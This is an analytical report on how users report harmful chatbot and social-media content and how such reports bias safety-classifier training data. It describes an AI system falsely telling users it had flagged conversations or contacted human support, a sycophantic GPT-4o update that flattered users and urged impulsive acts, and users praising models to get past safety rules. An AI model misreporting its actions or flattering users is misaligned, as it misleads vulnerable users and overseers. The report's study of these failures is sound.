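Most of these reasons would suit a social network, but none obviously fits a chatbot that encourages a delusion or makes someone emotionally dependent, though the forms may offer other reasons. Mistral tells people who are unsure to pick the closest category. ChatGPT's "Safety or Legal concern" covers almost any serious complaint, but by itself it doesn't distinguish encouragement of suicide from a copyright dispute.

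OpenAI's reviewers can correct a report filed under the wrong category. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that reported content sometimes breaks a different rule from the one the user chose, and that it then acts on the violation it found. This should prevent many false "no violation" labels. The published figures on notices still use the category the person reporting chose, so outsiders can't tell from them what reviewers decided.

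Another complication is that characters in companion apps can have human creators. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* says users can report any character or message within the companion app, and that reports are anonymous.

Clicking to give feedback takes little effort but can expose a lot of private information. When someone rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, though it removes the link to the user's identity before using the data. Google's trained reviewers read feedback and the associated conversations. A report from Gemini in Google's office software can also include the documents and emails that Gemini was using. Someone who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might reasonably decide not to send that conversation to strangers.

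### What companies do with the data

Ratings and safety flags can lead to different kinds of training. Anthropic says it may use ratings to train its AI models. It normally excludes conversations in its business products from training, but says it may use them if the user rates an answer. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules, and this is much closer to training a safety classifier.

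Anthropic also describes how its existing classifiers flag conversations. If it trains its next classifiers on those conversations, it could create the same feedback loop as with insults and coercion. User reports can weaken that loop only if they reach the team that trains the classifiers.

Google wrote in 2024 that it uses feedback on Gemini to improve its products and machine-learning technologies, but did not specify whether this meant the chatbot, the classifiers or both. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside classifiers and other automated detection. The penalties it names include closing accounts, restricting shared links and hiding custom chatbots. These work when a user has done something wrong, but when ChatGPT's own answer is the problem, the remedy is to change the model or its safeguards.

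Users may not hear what happened to their report. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT in September 2025. They used OpenAI's web form and chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason. Within two weeks they received one reply, with no indication of which report it was about. The test was small, and 20 reports from one account on one day may look like duplicates. The test also can't show whether anyone read the other 19 reports. But a real teenager who got no answer could easily conclude that reporting is pointless.

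### Google Play's rule and the DSA

Google requires many AI apps in its Play store to have a reporting feature. It announced the rule in October 2023 (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive*, 2023), and the rule took effect early the next year. Google says apps that generate content with AI "must" let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and developers "should" use the reports to inform filtering and moderation.

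Under the rule, developers "must" provide the button but only "should" learn from the reports, and that difference matters for training data. The rule covers image generators, apps in which a chatbot is a central feature, and apps that make voice or video recordings of real people. It doesn't cover email apps that suggest drafts, or apps whose only AI feature is summarising text. Requiring that users can report without leaving the app removes one obstacle, but a developer could still put a long form inside the app.

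EU law gives ChatGPT users a separate way to report illegal content. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page links to a form for these reports under Article 16. For other questions, the official contact point for EU users is an AI chat on OpenAI's help site, so some complaints about ChatGPT may have to start there, although the company also lists a phone number.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, making it the first generative AI service to fall under the law's strictest rules. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It will have to assess the risks from ChatGPT's design and undergo independent audits every year. The assessments and audits could examine ChatGPT's reporting flow, although other companies' risk assessments have often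 been too vague to provide that kind of detail.

### What a thumbs-down means

Most people who press thumbs-down probably aren't reporting harm. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google asks users to press it when they see something inaccurate, so a response that gives the wrong train time and one that encourages self-harm can produce the same signal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 20,000 are poor but harmless and 200 are dangerous. Half of the dangerous answers go to people who welcome them. Users press thumbs-down on 5% of the poor answers and 5% of the unwelcome dangerous ones, which makes 1,000 and 5. The share of thumbs-downs that concern danger is

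5 / (1,000 + 5) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose the chatbot asks what was wrong. Four of the five people with a dangerous answer choose "safety concern", as do 36 of the other 1,000. One in ten safety reports now concerns real danger, compared with one in 200 thumbs-downs. Choosing a category loses one of the five dangerous cases here, but without it a reviewer would have to read about 200 conversations to find each dangerous one.

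The 100 dangerous answers that users welcomed cause a worse problem. If users give 10 of them a thumbs-up, and engineers treat a thumbs-up as a sign of safety, dangerous answers labelled safe will outnumber those with a thumbs-down two to one in the training data.

### Feedback that users type

There is some evidence that people sometimes praise the wrong answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the feedback people type to a chatbot rather than what they click, such as "Great job!" or a request to fix a chart. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people got free access in return for sharing their chats.

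Liu and colleagues first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. Feedback was common. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, but that category included rephrasing a question or asking for more detail, as well as complaints.

They then scored the toxicity of 6,000 user messages with an automated tool. In both collections, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. Some LMSYS users also praised a model to encourage it to break its safety rules. The difference in toxicity was small, but it shows why a user's satisfaction is not good evidence that an answer was safe.

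There was little sign in the data that people punish a chatbot for refusing. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common whether the user reacted well, badly or not at all.

Collecting this feedback automatically was difficult. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out contained none. This step could easily miss harm that users describe in their own words.

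Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback improves a chatbot. They trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method promoted answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. The others had the small models imitate new answers by the stronger GPT-4o-mini. These are the scores for the WildChat data, where higher is better:

| Training | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, hard questions | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, hard questions |
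|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Promote praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Imitate new answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Imitate new answers where users had criticised the old ones | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the criticism shown to GPT-4o-mini | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the users' criticism gave the best results on short questions, but on hard ones both models did worse than when trained on random prompts. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that the hard questions already had clear instructions, which a model trained to guess what users really want may follow less closely.

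This experiment measured the quality of a chatbot's answers. It didn't train a safety classifier or use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It showed that feedback can help with one task and hurt another, so a company would need to test safety separately. Noisy feedback may also contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes this claim in its title.

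### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

The best-known problem with button ratings also arose in training a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

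OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

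The ratings were probably not the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI doesn't report testing the update with only the ratings removed.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI therefore relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to flatter people could do well in both. A safety classifier trained and tested on the same ratings would have a similar weakness, although OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a classifier.

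### Complaints that went elsewhere

Some people who say chatbots harmed them have complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator. For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* (2025), Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT filed over roughly a year. Many were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but several described delusions or severe distress.

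A mother in Utah reported in March 2025 that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. According to the complaint, she hadn't contacted the company because she couldn't find a phone number. Bystanders rarely know about private chats. She did, but a thumbs-down button in her son's conversation was not an obvious place for her to ask for help.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints about major AI companies in an FTC database. One person wrote that ChatGPT had joked about sexually assaulting a child during a conversation about their son's funeral. They kept screenshots but deleted their conversations and the app. The complaints are unverified, and some people had confused unrelated crypto services with the AI company xAI.

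A complaint to the FTC is unlikely to become a training example. The agency uses complaints to direct investigations and spot trends, and it removes personal details before releasing them, so a company reading the published version couldn't easily find the conversation.

Reporting harm to the company can also fail for reasons that a shorter form wouldn't fix. Brooks repeatedly wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and included excerpts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, told Nolan that most replies were generic or irrelevant. Some gave advice about personalisation settings. Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but that nobody had set them up to trigger a response.

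ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review. It had no such ability, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. A complainant in Pennsylvania told the FTC that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour. A user who believes the chatbot has already filed a report has little reason to file one, which is an obstacle that ordinary reporting forms don't have. Brooks wrote to OpenAI anyway, but others may not.

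He later sued OpenAI. The complaint, published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic while knowing that some users would suffer. OpenAI has since written that a court combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. Lawsuits can bring out far more detail than a web form, but few people will sue.

### Estimates that don't need reports

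OpenAI has estimated how many users are in crisis by analysing their conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, gives these figures:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
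| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people, and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year.

OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whatever ChatGPT had done, and many of them may have received a good answer. The FTC counted people who chose to complain about the product, including those with billing problems. The gap between the two counts is therefore not a reporting rate, but it shows how little a regulator could learn about the scale of distress from complaints alone.

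Analysing conversations has its own errors. OpenAI warns that finding most of the dangerous conversations means accepting false alarms, because the dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose that 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's 0.01%. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms:

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

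Only about one in twelve flagged messages would be a true case. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially, and it doesn't state in its post how often its detection is right.

Experts don't always agree on labels either. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's answers in serious mental-health situations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Experts can judge answers that users welcomed, which user ratings can't do reliably, but somebody must first decide what to look for. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, months after the Utah mother's complaint. Even a classifier that applies a written policy needs somebody to notice the harm and write the policy.

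### How much friction matters here

The evidence on chatbots shows much more about what feedback means than about how many reports friction prevents. OpenAI's instructions list the steps for reporting a conversation, but not how many people give up at each step. CCDH's researchers completed all 20 of their reports, so their test measured the company's replies rather than the difficulty of the form. Liu and colleagues studied people who had already typed their feedback.

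Prompting people to report after they disliked a video succeeded in Ofcom's trial, which suggests that a chatbot's thumbs-down is a good place to start a report, as it is in ChatGPT. But the size of the effect may differ, because the trial's participants were watching strangers' videos, whereas a chatbot's user may have spent weeks confiding in it.

The most useful missing figure is the share of dangerous answers that users report, broken down by type of harm and by whether the user welcomed the answer. OpenAI could estimate it by checking which of the conversations that clinicians have already judged were rated or reported by the user. It would also need to publish how many of those reports reached the people who train its classifiers.

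## Which low-friction designs still give usable signals?

Making reports easier to send helps a classifier only if reviewers can turn them into labels. Reports give a usable signal if there are enough of them, they cover different kinds of harm and people, and each contains enough information to label. A design can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a one-tap report button may triple the number of reports but leave reviewers guessing what was wrong.

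### The longer form that more teenagers finished

Facebook's early work with teenagers is the best reason not to judge a reporting form by its length. The company developed the reporting flow with researchers at the Yale Center for Emotional Intelligence, according to notes published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). Facebook asked teenagers what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, and used their answers to offer specific help.

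Completion rose from 11% to 82% despite the extra steps, which convinced Béjar that teenagers will go through more steps if the steps help them. The number of people who leave at each screen is a better measure of friction than the number of clicks, because some clicks are harder than others. Choosing between two legal terms and saying "I feel embarrassed" each take one click, but most people find the legal choice much harder.

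These are company figures and don't come from a controlled comparison. The early flow dealt with bullying and harassment, while the later one covered more kinds of problems, so more of the teenagers who opened it may have found an option that fitted.

A high completion rate doesn't guarantee many useful labels either. Most of what people reported to Facebook at the time broke no rule. If a tenth of finished reports were about content that did, 100 teenagers who opened the early flow would have produced about one confirmed violation. In the later flow, 100 would have produced about eight, plus 74 reports of things the rules allowed. Facebook could offer help without reviewing every case, but it would have needed reviewers to produce labels.

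An older part of Facebook's system let people who disliked a photo ask the friend who had posted it to take it down. Having to write the message themselves put many people off. Only 20% of those who chose this option sent one, compared with 51% when Facebook supplied a standard message, according to Shareable's *Can Science Make Facebook More Compassionate*. More personal wording and other changes later more than tripled the rate at which people sent such requests, according to Pacific Standard's *Friends With Benefits*. These are also Facebook's own figures.

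The messages went to the friend instead of the review queue, so reviewers had nothing to label. That was often the right outcome because, as NetFamilyNews explained in 2013, most people who reported photos just disliked how they looked in them. The same route would be a poor choice for someone whose former partner had posted the photo to humiliate her.

Platforms also have to provide help when users report harm. When Béjar returned to the company in 2019, the tools his team had built for teenagers were gone. In *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram*, Béjar says his daughter had tried reporting unwanted contacts on Instagram and had received help "not once".

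### When AI suggests the category

A company could also keep the category step and have AI help with it. Sekwenz, Biswas, Hermann-Gsenger and Gadiraju tested two ways to do this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). They had 450 people in Germany use a mock social network with a form modelled on Facebook's German form for illegal content. Each participant saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the criminal law or other category that applied.

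A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one highlighted category with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several categories, with none preselected. For everyone with AI help, the researchers set the AI to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggested category | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
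| Chose correctly when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The 28-point gap when the AI was wrong is far too large to be chance. The five-point gap when it was right could easily be chance, and the evidence for the difference in speed is borderline. The AI misled people most when its mistakes were plausible, such as when it suggested incitement to crime for a post that was actually incitement to hatred. People noticed the mistake more often when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post.

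Which version is better depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is q, then

share of correct reports = q × P(correct | AI right) + (1 − q) × P(correct | AI wrong)

Based on the figures in the table, showing the arguments gives more correct reports than showing one suggestion unless the AI is right more than about 85% of the time. That threshold is rough, partly because the five-point gap is uncertain and partly because a real AI would make a different mix of mistakes. A company could show one suggestion when the model has proved reliable for a given kind of content, and the arguments otherwise.

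Neither kind of help improved the explanations people wrote. Trained raters found no reliable difference between the three groups in coverage of the legal points or depth of reasoning. The form already made everyone mark the relevant legal elements and evidence, which may have left the AI little to add.

The trial's accuracy tests compared the two AI groups with each other, so they don't show that either was more accurate than people without help. The researchers excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so the results can't show whether AI help encourages mistaken reports. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the four kinds of illegal content, which is encouraging, but all four were public posts and none targeted the participant. Even the faster version took more than three minutes, and ordinary users might be less patient than participants, who could earn a bonus for getting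 the category right.

For training data, the main danger is mistaking a pre-filled category for a human judgement. If a user leaves the AI's suggestion in place, the user appears to have agreed with it but may not have considered it. If the company then trains its next model on these records, that model learns to repeat the AI's mistakes. Collecting more reports won't fix this, because the AI tends to make the same mistake on similar posts.

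The company should therefore store the AI's suggestion, the user's answer and the reviewer's decision separately, and train only on the reviewer's decision. It could also hide the suggestion from a small random share of users and compare their answers with everyone else's to measure how much the suggestion changes users' answers. Reviewers, too, should probably decide before they see the suggestion, although Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues didn't test reviewers.

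### Does the user need to choose a category at all?

Shim and Jhaver asked 2,936 American adults to pick one of seven rule-breaking posts and report it through one of 54 randomly assigned forms. Some forms had no categories, some had nine, and some added subcategories. The forms also varied in whether they displayed the platform's rules, offered a text box, and told people that a human or a bot would review the report. Participants then rated the process on seven-point scales.

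The text box made the clearest difference. It raised people's rating of how fully they could express their objection from 4.94 to 5.67, and their rating of how demanding the form was from 3.66 to 3.86. Displaying the rules raised people's rating of how transparent the process was from 5.15 to 5.33, or to 5.44 with examples, without making the form noticeably more demanding. None of the features changed how likely people said they were to report something in future.

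When a reporting form had no text box, people felt better able to express themselves if they could at least choose a category. Categories made no difference when there was a text box, so a company that lets users explain the problem could probably drop the category step without making them feel less heard. Subcategories brought no clear benefit in either case.

The experiment can't show how many people would abandon each form, because everyone had to report something and the analysis excluded people who quit the survey. On Facebook, where people were free to leave, most didn't fill in an empty text box. A text box should therefore be optional.

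If users don't choose a category, a reviewer or a model must assign one. This avoids the wrong choices that were common in the German simulation. It also avoids the pre-filled suggestion, because the model can send the report to a team without showing the user its guess. But a model trained on few examples of coercion may send reports of it to the wrong team, so reviewers need an easy way to correct the category.

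The form can still ask users about things only they know, with questions such as "Did you agree to this picture being posted?" or "Do you know this person offline?" Users can answer these without knowing the rules, and their answers can determine the label.

Participants suggested two other features that would help with labelling. Ninety wanted to choose more than one category, for example when a nude picture is both non-consensual and a copyright violation. Fourteen wanted to highlight the part of a post that broke the rules, which could save a reviewer hours when a chatbot conversation is hundreds of messages long.

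### Sending the report first and explaining later

With a staged report, one tap sends the report and the service asks for details afterwards. Someone who doesn't give details has still reported the harm. In Ofcom's trial, a visible flag and a well-timed prompt greatly increased reporting. That suggests staged reporting would bring in more reports, but the trial didn't test asking for details later.

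A one-tap report works well for an insult, which a reviewer can judge from the words alone, but badly for a veiled threat that only the recipient understands. In an invented example, 1,000 people receive an insult and another 1,000 receive a veiled threat. In each group, 10% report the message if the form requires an explanation, and 30% do if one tap is enough. Reviewers can confirm 90% of the reported insults with or without an explanation. They can confirm 70% of the reported threats with an explanation but only 10% without one.

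| Form | Insults confirmed | Veiled threats confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation required | 90 | 70 |
| One tap and no further questions | 270 | 30 |
| One tap, and 20% explain afterwards | 270 | 66 |
| One tap, and 50% explain afterwards | 270 | 120 |

One-tap reporting alone triples the number of confirmed insults but cuts the number of confirmed threats by more than half. The staged form increases both only if at least 23% of the people who report threats add an explanation. A company should therefore track how many people add an explanation when reporting each kind of harm, as well as how many press the button.

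It also needs a label for reports that reviewers can't decide on. With one tap and no questions, reviewers would fail to confirm 270 of the 300 reported threats. If the company stored those as "no violation", it would train the classifier on nine threats labelled harmless for every one labelled correctly.

The service could ask for details only when a reviewer needs them, which would spare most people the extra work. But a question that arrives two days later may make someone relive the threat, or appear on a phone that their abuser can see. Users should be able to choose whether the service can contact them again.

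An offer to report that depends on software detecting the abuse, like LinkedIn's for private messages, never appears for abuse the software misses. Béjar described such a failure in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*. He sent a test comment on Instagram that called the recipient a whore and told her to kill herself, and Instagram's tools neither hid it nor warned him. He and his co-authors rated 64% of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers as ineffective or no longer available. Several of them campaign for regulation, so a neutral team might have rated some tools differently, but the test comment should have been easy to detect. An offer that appears when the user dislikes, deletes or blocks something would catch cases the software misses.

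### Context that the service already has

The service can also fill in information itself. Meta has promised to enter the web address and the user's name in the EU. This saves effort but won't help a reviewer understand a veiled threat. The report also needs the surrounding messages, any earlier blocks between the two accounts, and perhaps earlier reports.

Attaching this context automatically could help most with the harms for which one-tap reports work worst. Suppose it let reviewers confirm half of the unexplained threats in the example instead of a tenth. If 20% of people still added an explanation, reviewers would confirm 162 threats, compared with 66 without the context and 70 with the compulsory form.

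Privacy limits how much a service should attach to a report. A user may be willing to show a moderator one threatening message but not the six months of private conversation before it. The form could attach the nearest few messages, show the user exactly what it will send, and let her remove or add some. On an encrypted messenger, the app on her phone would have to attach them, because the company can't read the conversation.

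Reviewers may also see context that the classifier doesn't. The message about the pool, for example, is recognizable as a threat only to someone who knows who sent it. Engineers should either give the classifier the same context or leave out examples that make sense only with it. To do either, the company has to record what the reviewer saw.

None of the studies here measured the effect of automatic context. A company could test it cheaply on existing reports by having one group of reviewers label a sample with the extra messages and another group label the same sample without them. Specialists could then study each case in detail and judge which group was right more often.

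### Combining blocking and reporting

Many of the minors in Thorn's survey had blocked someone without reporting anyone. A block screen that asks for a reason could collect one from some people like them.

A service shouldn't automatically turn every block into a report. If 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly blocks followed harassment, reporting every block would give reviewers nine irrelevant cases for each relevant one. Suppose the service instead asked "Did this person make you feel unsafe?" after each block, and 60% of the harassed users and 5% of the others answered yes. Reviewers would receive 1,050 reports, 57% of them about harassment. The reports would miss 40% of the harassed users, but the other 60% would have reported the harassment with one extra tap.

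The block should take effect before the question appears, so that someone who closes the app is still protected. The service also needs to keep a copy of any messages the user agrees to report, since blocking might remove the conversation from view. It should ask before sending anything to reviewers, because people who think blocking exposes their private messages might stop blocking.

A combined block-and-report screen would probably help least with people the user knows offline, whom minors are less willing to report. A company that introduced one might therefore collect many more examples of abuse by strangers but only a few more of bullying by classmates. It can check this by adding an optional question about whether the user knows the person offline.

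### Asking what happened

In late 2021 Twitter began the largest published test of a simpler reporting question, asking people what had happened instead of which rule someone had broken. The company compared this to a doctor asking where it hurts rather than expecting the patient to make the diagnosis. It included women, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people at every stage of its research.

After six months of testing, Twitter released the new flow to everyone. It said that "actionable reports" had risen by 50%, according to Engadget, which didn't explain what counted as actionable or how Twitter made the comparison. The redesign also made it easier to report abuse aimed at someone else and added options for hate speech, so the new opening question may explain only part of the increase.

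Actionable reports can rise by 50% even as the average quality of reports falls. If 250 of 1,000 reports were actionable before and 375 of 2,000 were afterwards, Twitter would have gained 125 useful reports and 875 others. The change could still be worthwhile for training data if reviewers had time to check every report. The published figure also doesn't show whether the increase was spread across different kinds of harm.

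After the user described the problem, Twitter suggested a rule and asked whether it was right. This resembles the single suggestion in the German trial, which misled many people when it was wrong. Twitter said users could reject the suggestion, and that rejections would reveal gaps in its system. That's useful, but the error stays hidden when a user accepts the wrong rule. Twitter could have kept the benefit of the plain question and let its reviewers choose the rule. By 2025, X's flow again opened with a question about rules, judging by the copy in the German simulation.

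Béjar recommends a similar approach for unwanted messages, with reasons such as "because it's gross", "it's harassing me" and "it's fake". Teenagers can choose between these without knowing any policy. Reviewers still have to decide which rule, if any, applies before using an answer as a label, because "it's gross" could describe a sexual advance or a picture of an injury. The company can keep the user's answer as a separate record of how the message felt, which is useful when many people describe the same distress and no rule covers it. Twitter hoped its new questions would reveal such "unknown unknowns".

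A simple reporting option can also attract many poor reports. In August 2021 Twitter began testing a way to report misleading information in the US, South Korea and Australia. By the time it extended the test to three more countries, it had received 3.73 million reports about 1.95 million tweets. Twitter said that fewer than 10% of the tweets it sampled broke its rules, compared with an average of 20% to 30% for safety and abuse cases. It blamed the low rate on the many "off-topic" reports.

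Those reports may still have contained many usable examples. If the sample was representative, up to 195,000 of the reported tweets broke the rules. But all 1.95 million came from only 64,000 accounts, or about 30 each. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognise those accounts' favourite subjects instead of misinformation in general. Engineers can limit the number of examples per account and test the classifier on accounts that don't appear in the training data. To handle the volume, the company could order the queue by reporters' past accuracy instead of adding more screens.

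### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it gains | What it loses or risks | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in users' own terms, with help | Many more teenagers finish | More reports of things the rules allow | Which change raised completion, and whether adults respond the same way |
| One category suggested by AI | Quick, accurate choices when the AI is right | Users accept its mistakes, which can become labels | Whether it beats no help, and how many people give up |
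| AI arguments for and against several categories | Many more correct choices when the AI is wrong | About half a minute per report | Whether people would read them outside a paid study |
| Optional text box | Context, and a stronger sense of being heard | Slightly more effort, and many people leave it empty | How much the text improves labels |
| Reviewer or model assigns the category | No wrong choices by users | Information only the user has, unless the form asks for it | Accuracy for rare harms |
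| One tap, details later | Probably many more reports | Harms that need explaining may become rarer in the data | How many people add details, by kind of harm |
| Automatic context | Evidence for veiled threats and repeated harassment | Privacy, and labels that don't fit the text alone | Whether reviewers become more accurate |
| Combined block-and-report | Reports from people who now only block | Many irrelevant cases if every block counts | Whether people block less |
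| Asking what happened | 50% more actionable reports, according to Twitter | Someone else must connect the answer to a rule | Which harms and users account for the increase |

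## Can the bias be measured and corrected?

The correction itself is a single division. In the invented example, half of the apparent insults and half of the apparently coercive messages were harmful, but the classifier scored them at only 0.016 and 0.00125. Dividing each score by the labelling propensity recovers the truth:

insults: 0.016 / 0.032 = 0.5

coercive messages: 0.00125 / 0.0025 = 0.5

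Statisticians call this inverse weighting, because each recorded case counts 1/propensity times. A recorded insult stands for about 31 actual insults, and a recorded case of coercion stands for 400. In training, the method also removes the other 399 cases from the harmless examples, where the company had unknowingly put them.

The hard part of correcting the bias is estimating how likely harms are to be reported, since report counts alone can't distinguish a rare harm from a rarely reported one. To estimate this, a company can label a random sample of content, ask users about recent experiences, compare repeated reports of the same incident, or give different users different reporting flows.

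### Labelling a random sample

Companies can also calculate a propensity from the random samples they use to estimate prevalence. If a sample implies that the service carries 10,000 coercive messages and the company has recorded 25, the propensity is 25 / 10,000, or 0.0025.

The cost depends on how rare the harm is:

| Prevalence | Cases expected among 10,000 items | Items needed to find about 100 cases |
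|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 200,000 |

With 100 cases, chance alone can easily move the estimate by 20% in either direction. Five cases are nearly useless for a correction. If the service carries 20 million messages and a sample of 10,000 messages contains five cases of coercion, the estimated total is 10,000 cases, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,000. The propensity could then be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.008.

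Even Meta can publish only an upper limit on the prevalence of a type of violation that people see very rarely, as its *Prevalence* explains. An upper limit on the amount of harm gives only a lower limit on the propensity to report it, which isn't enough to calculate how much harm the reports miss.

Meta samples views rather than items, which suits its aim of measuring what people see. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. To estimate a propensity, engineers would have to sample items instead, or divide each sampled view's weight by the item's total views.

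Meta's audit also doesn't cover private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, where unwanted sexual advances are most common. In Instagram's 2021 survey, 68.6% of people who had received one in the past week said it happened in a direct message or chat. Reading random private messages would be a serious intrusion, and a company can't do it at all if the messages are encrypted. It could ask recipients for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

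### Searching where harm is more likely

Stratified sampling requires less reviewing because it takes more items from places where violations are common. If people saw more violations in Facebook Groups than in their main feed, for example, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. Each item then counts in proportion to the number it represents, so the heavier sampling doesn't inflate the estimate.

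Suppose a risk score puts 1 million of the 20 million messages in a high-risk group, and this group contains 8,000 of the 10,000 cases of coercion. If reviewers label 5,000 messages from this group and 5,000 from the rest, they can expect to find about 40 cases in the high-risk group. A simple random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five.

But a risk score trained on user reports may be low for coercion. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases were in the high-risk group, reviewers would find about ten there and two among the other 19 million messages. Each of those two would stand for 3,800 messages, so most of the estimate would depend on them. Stratified sampling is still unbiased, but it is least precise for the most underreported harms.

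Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more refined system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The more views an item has, and the higher its score from Pinterest's safety models, the more likely it is to enter the sample. The estimate then corrects for this:

prevalence = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p)

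Here the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and p is the item's chance of selection. For the same number of labels, a sample chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one chosen by views alone.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the score much worse in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the average error stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. Raising it to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the simulated sample to a fifth but made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even content that looks harmless has some chance of selection.

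Across policies, Pinterest's prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Unequal reporting would produce this result, but so might the difference in what is counted, since a post with a single report can have a million views. Pinterest doesn't publish the correlation or name the harms that users under-report, so the finding is a reason to distrust report counts in general but can't be used to correct them.

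### Using a language model to label the sample

Pinterest can afford daily audits because a language model, given the policy, does most of the labelling, which cuts the cost per thousand labels by about 95%. In three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, the model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, enough to detect a 5% to 6.5% change in prevalence from one week to the next.

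Pinterest checks the model against majority votes of three human reviewers and against labels from its policy experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes the experts' "Golden Set", which the company uses to compare models. In one policy area, one model found a share of violations 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer did, while another model's share was 4 points higher. Taking the majority vote of three models brought overall performance close to that of one reviewer.

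As with detecting psychosis in chatbot conversations, false alarms do the most damage when the harm is rare. Take a million items of which 1,000 break a rule, and a model that finds 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 900 violations and 999 harmless items, so the measured prevalence is almost twice the true figure. If the company knows the model's error rates, it can correct this:

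true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

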